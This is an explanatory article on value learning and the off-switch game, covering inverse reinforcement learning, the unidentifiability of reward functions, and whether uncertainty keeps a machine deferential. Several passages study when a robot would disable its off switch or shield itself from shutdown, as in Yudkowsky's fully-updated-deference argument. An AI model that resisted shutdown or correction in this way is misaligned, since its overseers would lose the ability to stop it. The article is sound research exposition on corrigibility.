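# Whether unidentifiable human values keep a value learner permanently deferential

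## Why would a machine that is unsure of human values let people stop it?

A value learner is a machine that tries to do what people want without knowing in advance what that is, and treats their behaviour as evidence. The idea comes from AI safety research, and its best-known advocate is Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley. Designers of AI systems usually write down an objective and build a machine to pursue it. Russell (2022) argues in *If We Succeed* that outside games and laboratories there is very little chance of writing the objective down completely and correctly, and that a capable machine with a slightly wrong objective is dangerous. A value learner starts without a fixed objective. Its uncertainty also seems to make it safer, because a machine that is unsure what people want has a reason to let them correct it.

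There is disagreement about how long uncertainty would give a machine a reason to let people stop it. The same behaviour always fits more than one account of what a person values, so a value learner might stay unsure for good, and some people hope it would therefore stay correctable for good. Others think the machine's initial assumptions will decide whatever behaviour leaves open, and that it will then act on the answer whether or not anyone objects.

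Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022), a blog essay on the dispute between Russell's research centre (CHAI) and its critics, illustrates the appeal of making a machine unsure of human values. A babysitting robot has instructions to take the children to the park on Saturdays. This Saturday the park is on fire, and the mother is barricading the door and screaming at the robot not to go. A robot with a fixed instruction would go anyway, but a robot whose goal is to serve the mother's wishes, whatever they turn out to be, would take the barricade as strong evidence about those wishes and stay at home.

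### Inferring values from behaviour

A value learner tries to learn a person's reward function, which is a rule that gives each situation and action a number for how good it is for that person. For one coffee drinker, the rule might give +3 to a cup at breakfast and −2 to the same cup at eleven at night. A policy is a rule saying what an agent does in each situation, such as "brew coffee before nine, herbal tea after dinner". The learner can see people's policies in their behavior, but it cannot see their reward functions, which people often could not write down if asked.

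To get from one to the other, the learner needs probabilities. Russell (2019), in *Human Compatible*, uses airline seats. A robot watches a woman called Harriet book a flight and wonders whether she cares about having an aisle seat. Its prior, meaning its probabilities before it sees the evidence, might be even: one half for "she wants the aisle", one half for "she doesn't mind". Harriet then accepts the window seat that the airline offers, though a seat map was there for her to look at. What the robot should make of this depends on its human model, which is its assumption about how likely each behaviour is, given each possible reward function. Say it assumes that a person who wants the aisle would do this one time in ten, and a person who doesn't mind seven times in ten. Bayes' rule multiplies each prior probability by the matching likelihood, which gives 0.05 for the aisle and 0.35 against,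 and then rescales the two so that they add up to one. The posterior, the robot's probability after the evidence, is one in eight that Harriet wants the aisle. (Russell tells the story without figures; these are only for illustration.)

Suppose that Harriet picks a window seat on every flight. She may like the view, or she may like having a wall to lean on while she sleeps. If every wall seat on her planes has a window, the two explanations predict the same bookings. Her reason is then unidentifiable from her bookings, which means that no amount of this kind of evidence can determine it. An observer who concludes that she likes the view is relying on something other than the bookings. Whatever makes a learner favour one hypothesis over another that fits the evidence equally well is called inductive bias, and in a Bayesian learner it sits in the prior and the human model. The bias does no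 harm until the robot has to decide whether Harriet would take a wall seat without a window.

Inverse reinforcement learning automates this kind of guesswork by inferring a reward function from observed behaviour. Ordinary reinforcement learning does the reverse, producing behaviour that scores well on a given reward function. Russell recalls that he thought of the inverse method after he and two colleagues wanted to simulate how insects move in 1997, because they knew the behaviour but not what reward to use. A robot that watches a man make coffee every morning can likewise infer that he values coffee. The inferred reward is the man's, so the robot should not come to want coffee for itself.

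Inverse reinforcement learning also assumes that the person behaves as though nobody were watching, but people act differently when someone is learning from them. Someone showing a helper how to load the dishwasher slows down, explains, and points out the pan that must never go in. An assistance game allows for this. It has two players, a person who knows the reward function and a robot that does not, and the robot's only goal is to maximise that function on the person's behalf. The person can choose actions that teach the robot, which can interpret them as teaching.

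In one of Russell's toy games, Harriet values paperclips at somewhere between nothing and a dollar each, and staples at a dollar minus that amount. She first makes two paperclips, two staples, or one of each. The robot then makes ninety paperclips, ninety staples, or fifty of each. In the game's only equilibrium (a pair of strategies that neither player gains by changing alone), she makes two staples if paperclips are worth less than 44.6 cents to her, two paperclips if they are worth more than 55.4 cents, and one of each in between. The robot then makes more of whatever she made. It never learns the exact value, but this ignorance hardly matters, because the range her choice reveals lets it serve her about as well as if it knew.

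### The off-switch game

Deference here means letting a person stop or correct the machine even though the machine could prevent it. A machine with a fixed objective has a reason to refuse, whatever the objective is, because it will probably fail at it once it is off. As Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". This reason follows from the objective and doesn't depend on a survival instinct.

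In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Abbeel and Russell (2016) asked what changes when the machine is a value learner. Their game is an assistance game reduced to a single decision. The robot has an action in mind and moves first. It can bypass the person and act at once, for instance by disabling its off switch. It can switch itself off. Or it can announce the action and wait for the person to either allow it or switch the robot off.

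Let *U* be the total utility that the person gets from the action. She gets *U* if the robot acts at once and 0 if it ends up off for any reason. Waiting gives her *U* if she lets the robot proceed and 0 if she stops it. The robot's goal is for her utility to be high, but it does not know *U* and has only a probability distribution over it. The person knows *U* and is rational, so she lets the action through when *U* is zero or more and presses the switch when it is negative.

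Seen from the robot's side, her decision can only help. If she lets the action proceed, then it was good for her and the robot gets to do it. If she presses the switch, the action was bad for her and the robot is better off not having done it. Theorem 1 of the paper turns this into a formula for Δ, the amount by which waiting beats the better of the other two moves:

Δ = min{ E[*U* | *U* > 0] · P(*U* > 0), E[−*U* | *U* < 0] · P(*U* < 0) }

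P is probability and E is the average that the robot expects. The first term is the good that the robot would give up by switching itself off, and the second is the harm that it would risk by acting at once. Waiting avoids both losses, so its advantage over the better of the other two options is the smaller loss. Neither term can be negative, so the robot never loses by waiting. If it thinks the action could be either good or bad, both terms are above zero and it strictly gains by waiting.

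Suppose a robot can take an action that is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −8 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 8 = 2.8, and switching off is worth 0. If the robot waits for an informed person to decide, she allows the action if it is good and stops it if it is bad, so waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6. That is 3.2 more than acting at once, which equals the expected harm (0.4 × 8) that her veto prevents.

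Russell's own example uses a range of possible values instead of two. A robot is about to book Harriet into an expensive hotel, and the net value to her is equally likely to be anything from −40 to +60. Booking at once is worth the average, +10. If the robot asks first, there is a 40 per cent chance that she says no and a 60 per cent chance that she says yes to something worth +30 on average, so asking is worth +18.

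The gain of 3.2 is what decision theorists call value of information, which is how much better an agent expects to do if it learns something before it acts. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe the parallel as exact. The person's decision informs the robot about the sign of *U*, and a standard theorem holds that free information never has negative expected value for an agent of this kind. They also show what happens without that information. If something like lightning trips the switch instead, in 40 per cent of cases whether the action is good or bad, the robot is just as uncertain and is switched off just as often. But waiting is now worth only 0.6 × 2.8 = 1.68, less than acting at once, so the robot should disable the switch. Uncertainty about *U* therefore makes the robot wait only if the decision to press the switch depends on *U*.

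The same logic makes the incentive disappear as the robot becomes sure. Keep the stakes at +10 and −8 and vary the probability that the action is good:

| Probability that the action is good | Worth of acting at once | Worth of waiting | Gain from waiting over the best alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −8 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.2 | −4.4 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.6 | 2.8 | 6 | 3.2 |
| 0.9 | 8.2 | 9 | 0.8 |
| 0.99 | 9.82 | 9.9 | 0.08 |
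| 1 | 10 | 10 | 0 |

In the last row the robot already knows what the person will say, so waiting is worth no more than acting and the robot has no incentive to wait. Russell points out that asking also takes up Harriet's valuable time. At a probability of 0.99, deducting just a tenth of a point for that time would be enough to make asking not worthwhile. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found the same pattern with a bell-shaped distribution over *U*: the incentive to wait grows with the spread and disappears as the spread shrinks to zero.

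A robot gains nothing by asking whether to take an action if it is certain whether the action's value is positive or negative, even if it is very unsure of the exact value. For example, it has nothing to gain by asking about an action it thinks is worth either +2 or +10, because both values are positive.

Theorem 1 depends on its assumptions. If people sometimes press the wrong button, the robot's incentive to defer weakens and can reverse. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, adds that a robot might not defer because it might not value learning or, if it does, might not be certain of learning what people actually prefer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note a limitation that matters in the long run. In their game, the person's decision about the switch is the robot's only source of information about *U*. A robot with other sources may do better to disable the switch, learn what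 it needs elsewhere, and then decide.

### Two predictions about the long run

The game covers a single decision, while a real value learner would keep collecting evidence for years. If every observation makes it a little surer, it moves down the table towards the last row and gradually loses its reason to defer, which would be a problem for a safety proposal.

If deference comes from uncertainty about human values, and no amount of behaviour can pin those values down, then the uncertainty never goes away and deference should never end. Russell states the premises of this hope in *Human Compatible*. He writes early on that uncertainty about objectives means machines "will necessarily defer to humans", and much later remarks in passing that machines will be "perennially uncertain" about human preferences. Quanta Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Will Do What We Ask. That's a Problem* (2020)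 reported his similar view that a machine will stay safe if it is unsure what people want and has to turn to them to find out.

Doubt about values that really are unidentifiable would also be justified, so designers who want a deferential machine would not have to program in more doubt than the evidence warrants. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the true Bayesian posterior. Doubt beyond that point strengthened its incentive to wait but made it less useful, and the loss grew with the number of actions it had to choose among.

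Russell does not make this argument when he directly discusses the long run, however. In *Human Compatible*, he asks whether a robot that learns more and more about Harriet will eventually stop deferring to her, and answers "yes and yes". The first yes is benign. If the robot's prior gives at least some probability to Harriet's true preferences, its beliefs will become more accurate as it becomes more certain. If she values paperclips at 12 cents, it will eventually believe that she does. It will then stop deferring to her, but she won't mind because it will do what she would have done in its place.

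The danger is that a robot can stop asking permission while it is wrong. If its prior rules out anything below 25 cents, it can never learn that the true value is 12 cents. It will typically settle on 25 cents, the nearest value it allows, become sure of it, and stop deferring. Russell calls this hardly dire for stationery, but he then considers the same error in weighing length of life against quality of life for a seriously ill patient. A similar failure occurs when the robot's list of things Harriet might care about is incomplete. If the list omits the colour of the sky, a robot managing the climate for her will turn the sky orange for a slight improvement in rainfall. Russell's remedy is a prior that excludes nothing and leaves room for attributes nobody has thought of yet. He adds that, as far as he knows, no working robot of this kind exists.

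Both of his answers describe a learner that ends up certain, but in the window-seat case the learner runs out of useful evidence while it is still unsure. Under Bayes' rule, the odds between two hypotheses after an observation equal the odds before it multiplied by the ratio of the observation's probabilities under the two hypotheses. If both hypotheses predict every booking equally well, that ratio is always 1, so a robot that starts with odds of 95 to 5 in favour of "likes the view" will still hold those odds after ten thousand flights.

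Both sides can cite that number. Optimists can say that the 5 per cent never goes away, so the robot always has some reason to check with Harriet. Their opponents can reply that the 95 per cent came from the robot's designers, or whatever process gave the robot its prior, rather than from Harriet. On this view, the learner's own inductive bias fills every gap in the evidence, and the machine acts on the result. A concession in *If We Succeed* helps this side. Russell writes that unresolvable uncertainty about objectives can be averaged out, leaving an equivalent problem with one definite objective. He adds at once that this step is invalid as long as the machine can acquire more evidence.

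Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a long-standing critic of the proposal, makes this claim most forcefully. In an exchange published by Astral Codex Ten, he argued that a learner stops exploring once it is fully updated, meaning that it has taken in all the evidence about human values that it thinks worth collecting. This may happen long before it is certain of anything. The learner can also see this point coming, so it has reason to protect itself from shutdown in the meantime. Russell objected that the critics' argument ends with a machine that is certain of a very bad objective, which could happen only if its prior gave every other objective a probability of zero. He added that a learner that ended up very slightly wrong would probably still serve people far better than their own unaided efforts. Yudkowsky answered that under any learning rule anyone now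 knows how to state, the average over the remaining possibilities would be so far from real human values that maximising it would destroy everything people value. The Astral Codex Ten essay does not pick a winner, and it identifies the crux as whether the machine could end up with a wrong model of human values that nobody can correct.

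## What does a rational person's behaviour leave unknown, and when does it matter?

A value learner cannot discover all of a person's values from her behaviour, even if she always does what is best by her own reward function, the learner knows this, and it can watch her for as long as it likes. This is the learner's easiest case. Real people make mistakes, and learning their values is harder when the learner cannot tell which of their actions are mistakes.

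Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out which reward functions fit a given policy. They considered a person acting in a known environment, meaning a set of situations (or states), the actions open to her in each one, and the chance that each action leads to each next state. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, state the result for the case in which each state has its own reward. Her policy is the best one available exactly when

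(P − A)(I − γP)⁻¹R ≥ 0

for every alternative action. Here R is the list of rewards, P is the table of chances of moving from one state to another under her policy, and A is the same table for the alternative action. I is the identity matrix, and γ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 for how much a reward counts if it comes one step later instead of now. The product (I − γP)⁻¹R is the total reward that she can expect from each state onwards if she keeps to her policy. The inequality holds if she could never do better by taking the alternative action once and then going back to her policy.

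Each choice the learner sees rules out the reward functions under which another choice would have been better, but many always remain. One is the function that gives zero reward everywhere, since it makes every choice equally good. Ng and Russell proposed choosing among the remaining functions with an inductive bias, a rule of thumb that favours the one under which the person's policy beats the alternatives by the widest margin.

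### The coffee machine in the warm corner

An office worker walks every morning to the coffee machine, which stands in a warm corner. She may go for the coffee, the warmth, or both. The table lists four reward functions a learner might consider, and where she would go under each if somebody moved the machine.

| Her reward function | Machine in the warm corner | Machine in a cold corner, equally near | Machine in a cold corner, three minutes further away |
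|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee +3, warmth 0, each minute of walking −0.5 | Warm corner | Cold corner | Cold corner |
| Coffee +6, warmth 0, each minute of walking −1 | Warm corner | Cold corner | Cold corner |
| Coffee 0, warmth +3, each minute of walking −0.5 | Warm corner | Warm corner | Warm corner |
| Coffee +2, warmth +1, each minute of walking −0.5 | Warm corner | Cold corner | Warm corner |

While the machine stays in the warm corner, all four reward functions predict the same walk, so watching her in the mornings is as uninformative as watching Harriet choose window seats. Moving the machine to a cold corner nearby would show whether she cares more about coffee or warmth. Moving it further away would show whether she cares about warmth at all, because in the bottom row the extra walk subtracts 1.5 points and coffee is worth only one point more than warmth. The top two rows predict the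 same behaviour in every column, and would do so for any arrangement of the office.

Amin and Singh call the difference between the top two rows representational unidentifiability. Multiplying every reward by the same positive number, or adding the same number to the reward of every state, changes no choice in any environment. They also include the reward of zero everywhere in this category, since no experiment can rule it out. They call the other differences experimental unidentifiability, because the right experiment would remove them.

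Moving the coffee machine helps the learner only if it then sees the office worker make a choice, and only if she knows where the machine is. If she hasn't heard about the move, she will go to the warm corner for coffee, and it will look to the learner as if she came for the warmth. The experiment also comes too late for a robot that has to act on her behalf in the new layout before anyone has seen her choose in it.

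A learner that could arrange environments at will would need few of them. Amin and Singh's procedure first finds the states that a person likes best and least by offering her choices between many pairs of states at a time, which halves the number of candidates each round. It then offers her a choice between each remaining state for certain and a gamble between the best and worst states, and adjusts the odds until she is nearly indifferent. If tea is as good to her as a 70 per cent chance of the best state and a 30 per cent chance of the worst, tea is worth 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1. For *d* states and an error of at most ε, the number of environments grows only in proportion to log(*d*/ε).

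Amin and Singh consider this much control unrealistic. They also ran simulations in mazes of 100 squares, where the experimenter could only add or remove walls. One square was worth 10 to the simulated agent, five were worth 1, and the rest were worth nothing. They tried more than a thousand variants of the standard method that each used a single maze, and even the best misjudged at least one square by more than 5 points on average. If an experimenter has a restricted choice of environments, any ambiguity left after trying all of them will remain.

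An assistance game lets the person teach the robot, but it does not remove the need for new environments. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh, 2017) points out that the original version of the game takes place in a single environment, so the ambiguity remains.

### When ambiguity is harmless

A colleague who only wants to know where the office worker will be at nine o'clock doesn't need to know why she goes there. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues turn this idea into a general test in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2023). They treat a source of data as a function *f* that takes a person's reward function and returns the data that person would produce. Even unlimited data can only narrow the possibilities to a class of reward functions for which *f* returns the same data.

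What the learner wants to do with the reward function is a second function, *g*. Its output might be a policy for a robot. If two reward functions give the same *g*, it doesn't matter which of them the learner ends up with. Ambiguity is harmless when, for every pair of reward functions,

*f*(R₁) = *f*(R₂) implies *g*(R₁) = *g*(R₂).

This means that if two reward functions produce the same data, they must also give the same answer for the intended use. In the coffee example, *f* is the first column of the table, which is the same for all four reward functions. If *g* is where to find her while the machine stays put, all four give the same answer. If *g* is where to find her after the machine has moved, they give different answers, and which one the learner uses depends on its inductive bias.

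Skalse and colleagues proved that if a person always acts optimally in an environment, and sometimes takes each of the actions that are equally good for her, her policy narrows the reward function down to exactly those under which the same actions are best. This is enough for a robot to find the best policy for that environment, however many reward functions remain. Skalse and colleagues also proved that a learner can rule out more reward functions by combining data sources that leave different ambiguities. They suggest collecting data from several environments, because most sources leave similar ambiguities within a single one.

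### Different rewards behind the same choices

Some reward functions look nothing like each other and still lead to the same choices. Skalse and colleagues build on an example that Ng, Harada and Russell described in 1999, called potential shaping. It applies to rewards for moves, where R(*s*, *a*, *s*′) is the reward for going from state *s* to state *s*′ by action *a*. The new reward function is

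R₂(*s*, *a*, *s*′) = R₁(*s*, *a*, *s*′) + γΦ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*).

The potential Φ can give any number to each state, except that a state in which everything is over must get zero.

Suppose the office worker can drink water worth 4 at her desk, or walk into the corridor and from there to a coffee worth 10. Either drink ends the episode. Let γ be 0.9, the desk's potential be 1 and the corridor's potential be 10.

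| Move | Original reward | Reward after shaping |
|---|---|---|
| Desk to corridor | 0 | 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 1 = 8 |
| Corridor to coffee | 10 | 10 + 0 − 10 = 0 |
| Desk to water | 4 | 4 + 0 − 1 = 3 |

She loves coffee under the original function, but under the shaped one she gets nothing from coffee and a great deal from stepping into a corridor. Shaping lowers the total for fetching coffee from 0.9 × 10 = 9 to 8 and the total for water from 4 to 3, so the total for coffee is still higher by 5. Both totals fall by the potential of the desk, where she starts. The corridor's potential cancels out because the first move adds it and the second subtracts it.

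The same cancellation happens in any layout of the office, but it depends on the discount factor. If she became so impatient that γ dropped to 0.3, coffee would be worth only 3 under the original function and she would drink water. Under the shaped function, with the rewards in the table unchanged, she would still go for coffee. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, show that watching a person under two discount factors, or in sufficiently different environments, can reveal her reward function up to an added constant. They assume that her choices are somewhat random in a known way, and that her reward depends on her state and action but not on where the action leads.

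### Using the reward function somewhere new

What a learner finds out in one environment may be of little use in another. Suppose a drinks machine dispenses coffee half the time and tea half the time, and the office worker's choices show that pressing the button is worth 3 to her on average. Coffee may be worth 6 and tea 0, or the other way round. If a replacement machine dispenses tea nine times out of ten and coffee otherwise, pressing its button is worth 0.6 in the first case and 5.4 in the second. Pressing it could even be harmful, because values of 106 for coffee and −100 for tea also average 3 on the old machine but average −79.4 on the new one.

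Skalse and colleagues proved a general version of this. For any values assigned to the actions whose consequences differ between the old environment and the new one, some reward function fits the person's old behaviour perfectly and gives those actions exactly those values in the new environment. The result depends on letting the reward vary with where an action leads, and it shows only that such reward functions exist, not that a sensible learner would settle on one. But if a learner avoids them, it must do so because of its inductive bias. Skalse and colleagues note that if the two environments have very different reachable states, the learned reward function will mostly depend on that bias.

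This matters for robots that can do things people can't, because the available actions are part of the environment. If someone has never been able to rewire a building's heating, her behaviour hasn't shown what she would think of doing so.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, extend the analysis to the three standard human models, one of a faultless person and two of people whose choices are noisy but lean towards what is best. Under all three, the ambiguity is harmless if the robot uses the reward function where it learned it, but the reward function isn't guaranteed to work elsewhere. They also study misspecification, where the truth lies outside what the learner's prior or human model allows. The standard models tolerate some of these errors, but even a mild mistake about the discount factor, or about where actions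 lead, can make the inferred reward function very wrong. The office worker who hasn't heard that the machine has moved is a simple case, because the learner assumes she knows the new layout when she is choosing based on the old one. Skalse and Abate doubt that anyone can ever completely remove ambiguity and misspecification, except perhaps in very narrow domains.

### Comparisons as evidence

A learner can also show a person two short clips of behaviour and ask which she prefers. Developers use such comparisons to fine-tune large language models. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, examined the usual model of these preferences, in which a person tends to prefer the clip with the higher total reward. They proved that even unlimited comparisons can fail to determine the best policy, and found three ways this happens.

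The person's comparisons can fail to show what a robot should do because she makes no errors. Suppose the robot can choose a safe option worth 0 or a gamble with two equally likely outcomes, one good and the other worth −10. The gamble is worth +0.5 on average if the good outcome is worth 11, and −0.5 if it is worth 9. Either way, the person prefers the good outcome to the safe option and the safe option to the bad outcome, so her comparisons of these three never reveal whether the robot should gamble.

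Tasks that can end early cause a different failure. Suppose a robot loses a point for every step it takes before reaching a goal, so its best policy is to hurry. Adding 2 points to every step turns the loss into a gain, and the best policy is now to avoid the goal. But a person comparing two clips of equal length would make the same choice as before, because the change adds the same amount to both. Knox and colleagues report that learning under the usual model went catastrophically wrong in simple simulated tasks unless they corrected for this. Amin and Singh could treat an added constant as harmless because every state in their model receives it, whereas in a task that ends, the constant is added only until the end.

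The discount factor has no effect on the person's answers if each clip is only one step long, as in the best-known work on language models that Knox and colleagues cite. A single step involves no delay, so her answers contain no information about her patience. The office worker's comparisons would show that she prefers coffee to water, but not whether she would walk down the corridor to get coffee.

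A person who makes errors can be more informative than one who doesn't. In a common model of such errors, she picks the better of two clips about 73 per cent of the time if it is better by one point and about 88 per cent if it is better by two. A learner that knows this rule can infer how much she cares from how often she errs. Skalse and colleagues proved that unlimited comparisons of this kind, between clips of any length, determine the reward for every move possible in the environment. They warn that this result relies heavily on the errors having exactly the assumed form. If a person makes no errors, the learner can find out how much she cares by asking her to compare gambles instead of single outcomes.

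Knox and colleagues suggest a different human model, in which people prefer the clip whose decisions fall least short of the best ones available. Someone who thinks the gamble is worth taking will therefore prefer taking it and losing to playing safe. Knox and colleagues proved that such comparisons determine the best policies, whether or not people make errors. The model also predicted the choices of people recruited online better than the usual one did, but it assumes that people can recognise a good decision when they see one.

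### Which ambiguities could affect deference

A robot in the off-switch game gains nothing by waiting if it already knows whether acting is better than switching off. An ambiguity can therefore give it a reason to defer only if acting is better under some of the reward functions that remain possible and switching off is better under others.

The permanent ambiguities produce no such disagreement. Doubling every reward doubles the value of an action but cannot turn a good action into a bad one. A robot that serves several people would also need a common scale for weighing their interests, which cannot be inferred from their separate choices. Potential shaping changes the value of acting and the value of switching off by the same amount, as long as the robot uses the person's discount factor. At the office worker's desk, the value of an option that ended the episode would fall from 0 to −1,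 just as the value of coffee falls from 9 to 8. If she cares about nothing, neither option is better for her.

The ambiguities that do produce disagreement are temporary, at least in principle. The replacement drinks machine may be worth using or harmful, and the gamble may be worth +0.5 or −0.5. A constant added to the reward at every step can determine whether continuing is better than stopping, which is what a person holding the off switch has to judge. In each case, her decision would supply the missing evidence, provided she understands what the robot is about to do. The robot has a reason to wait for her answer, but once it knows she would allow the gamble, it has no reason to ask about the same gamble again.

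If a perfectly rational person's choices can never resolve an ambiguity about her values, that ambiguity gives a robot no reason to defer to her. Two reward functions that agree about every choice she could face also agree about whether she would press the switch, so the robot can't learn which is right by waiting to see if she presses it. An ambiguity that her choices could resolve can still last for years if nobody puts her in the situation that would reveal the answer. The robot will then still be unsure when it first meets that situation, and her decision will be worth waiting for.

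## What stays hidden when people's mistakes are unknown too?

A woman plays chess at her club every week and wins about half of her games. Her moves fit two explanations equally well. She may want to win and sometimes play badly, as anyone watching would say, or she may want to lose and sometimes win by mistake.

The learner correctly assumed that the office worker who walked to the warm corner never made mistakes. It can't assume this about a real chess player, so it has to infer from the same moves both what she wants and how well she pursues it.

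Armstrong and Mindermann gave this problem its standard form in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017). They call the process that turns a person's reward function into behaviour a planner. It includes all her skills and biases, and it may be perfectly rational, forgetful or perverse. Formally, a planner *p* maps a reward function *R* to a policy. The pair (*p*, *R*) is compatible with her behaviour if *p*(*R*) = π, where π is the policy she actually follows.

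Armstrong and Mindermann also assume the learner knows her whole policy. It can already predict what she would do in every possible position, so any remaining doubt can't come from a lack of data.

### Any reward function fits any behaviour

Their Theorem 1 states that for every policy π and every reward function *R*, some planner *p* satisfies *p*(*R*) = π. The proof uses a planner that returns π whatever reward function it receives.

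Even a learner that knew everything about the chess player's behaviour therefore couldn't rule out any reward function without assuming something about her planner. The theorem shows only that a suitable planner exists, and the one in the proof is very strange. Armstrong and Mindermann also describe several explanations that always fit, three of which they call degenerate. The table applies them to the chess player.

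| Explanation | What she wants | How she chooses | What a robot that believed it would do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensible | To win (+1 for a win, −1 for a loss) | Looks two moves ahead and picks what seems best for her aim | Suggest stronger moves |
| Mirrored | To lose (−1 for a win, +1 for a loss) | Looks two moves ahead and picks what seems worst for her aim | Suggest blunders |
| Indifferent (degenerate) | Nothing (0 for everything) | Makes these moves whatever she wants | Find nothing to help with |
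| Greedy (degenerate) | To make exactly the moves she makes (+1 for each, 0 for any other) | Picks the move with the highest immediate reward | Keep her playing exactly as she does |
| Anti-greedy (degenerate) | To avoid the moves she makes (−1 for each, 0 for any other) | Picks the move with the lowest immediate reward | Get her to play anything else |

The first two rows are a mirrored pair: two explanations of the same behaviour, one with a planner and a reward function, the other with the reversed planner and the opposite reward function. The reversed planner −*p* does with any reward function what *p* would do with its opposite, so −*p*(*R*) = *p*(−*R*). Giving it the opposite reward function reverses everything twice:

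−*p*(−*R*) = *p*(*R*) = π.

The move that seems worst for losing is also the move that seems best for winning, so the two explanations predict the same moves in every game. They would also predict the same timing if she had an off switch to press, but they would differ on what she meant by pressing it.

Moving the coffee machine showed whether the office worker wanted coffee or warmth. But changing the chess player's opponent, opening or prize money cannot show what she wants, because the two reversals cancel in every situation. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore add a third kind of ambiguity to Amin and Singh's two, which matters a great deal to anyone trying to help her and which experiments may fail to remove.

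*Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever*, a blog post by Armstrong, includes another compatible pair. The chess player plans perfectly, and her reward function is whatever makes her actual moves the best ones, so every blunder is something she wanted to do. Economists who infer preferences from choices take a milder version of this view. Armstrong and Mindermann think it often works well enough but can go too far, since failing to reach a goal doesn't show that a person wanted to fail.

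Some of these ambiguities already appear in ordinary research. AI researchers often use a standard formula for how often a person picks the worse of two options, and treat those choices as noise in her planner. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of both fields, explain that economists get the same formula from a person who makes no errors. In the economists' version, each option has an extra reward that only she can see and that changes from one occasion to the next, and she always picks the option with the highest total. If she takes tea on a day when the formula makes coffee more likely, a robot should bring her coffee if it treats her choice as an error, but tea if it attributes the choice to a passing taste.

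### Why a helper needs a theory of mistakes

A robot that only has to copy the chess player doesn't need to know which explanation in the table is right, because they all predict the same moves. It does need to know once it tries to play on her behalf and do better than she would.

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, made this point in *The easy goal inference problem is still hard* (2015). He imagined a learner with unlimited computing power and a lookup table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations, which had to find any reasonable approximation to what that person wants. He called this the easy version of the problem because it removes every practical obstacle, and he thought it was still far from solved.

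Researchers normally improve a model of behaviour by making it more accurate. A perfectly accurate model of the chess player plays exactly as she does, blunders included. To play better than she does, a robot has to know which parts of her behaviour to keep and which to discard, and a more accurate model doesn't help it tell them apart. Christiano concluded that the model of her errors is "the main affair". He also doubted that writing down how people fall short of their goals would be any easier than writing down a complete model of their behaviour. A robot could in principle pursue whatever evolution optimised the human brain for, but that is probably something like reproductive success, which nobody wants a robot to pursue for them.

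Simple error models work in narrow domains. Christiano's example was driving from one place to another. Most drivers want to reach their destination and are fairly good at getting there. Rawat and Rust describe how a team working with Google Maps has since inferred travellers' preferences from 110 million trips and improved the quality of suggested routes by 16 to 24 per cent. Christiano doubted that the method would extend to designing a city or running a company, where people's mistakes are harder to tell from their aims.

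### How much a wrong explanation could cost

A robot that can't tell the sensible explanation from the mirrored one might try to hedge. Suppose it takes over the chess player's game and is strong enough to force a win, a loss or a draw. Its regret is how far her result falls short of the best she could have got, judged by her true reward function. If it wins, its regret is 0 if she wanted to win and 2 if she wanted to lose. If it loses, the figures are the other way round. A draw gives a regret of 1 in both cases, which is half the largest possible regret, and no other choice has a smaller worst case.

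Half is the general limit, as Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) proved in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* for a robot whose reward signal may be wrong. In one example, a household robot's reward sensor short-circuits in the shower and gives the maximum reading. Without information about how the signal might go wrong, the robot can't distinguish a malfunction from the best place in the house. It can't safely switch to baking cakes either, because the signal for cakes might be the faulty one. Armstrong and Mindermann apply the result to value learning by treating a person's behaviour as a corrupted version of the ideal behaviour for her reward function.

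The proof pairs each reward function with its opposite. Under the reward function with the widest gap between the best and worst policies, the best policy earns a total of *M* and the worst earns *m*. If the robot's policy earns *V*, its regret is *M* − *V*. Under the opposite reward function, the robot's policy earns −*V* and the best policy earns −*m*, so the robot's regret is *V* − *m*. The two regrets add up to *M* − *m*, which is the largest regret any policy can have under any reward function. At least one of them must therefore be half of that or more.

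*On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) has a similar theorem about the share of attainable value that a robot loses. In its simplest illustration, a person cares only about being in one of two states, and the robot doesn't know which. The best it can do is alternate between them, which loses half the value whichever state the person cares about.

The bound describes the worst case but doesn't measure how likely that case is. A learner that is 99 per cent sure of the sensible explanation will usually expect little regret, but that confidence can't have come from the chess player's moves, which leave its odds unchanged, as Harriet's bookings did. The bound also depends on every reward function remaining possible. Everitt and colleagues got better results for some robots by assuming that the signal is reliable in certain safe states and wrong in only a limited number of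 others. They suggest the laboratory as a safe state because designers could check the signal there.

### Why preferring simple explanations does not help

Infinitely many theories fit any set of data, and scientists usually prefer the simpler ones, following Occam's razor. A learner could do the same by using a prior that favours simple pairs of planner and reward function. This looks promising because the explanation that the chess player wants to lose and plans backwards sounds more complicated than the explanation that she wants to win.

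Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description of something. They first compare the degenerate explanations with the simplest pair that fits her behaviour, whatever it is. Running that pair's planner on its reward function produces her policy, so a program for the pair needs only a short addition to become a program for the policy. Another short addition turns the policy into a degenerate pair, for instance "ignore the reward function and make these moves". If the simplest pair takes a million bits and the additions take 200, every degenerate pair takes at most 1,000,200. (These figures are only for illustration.)

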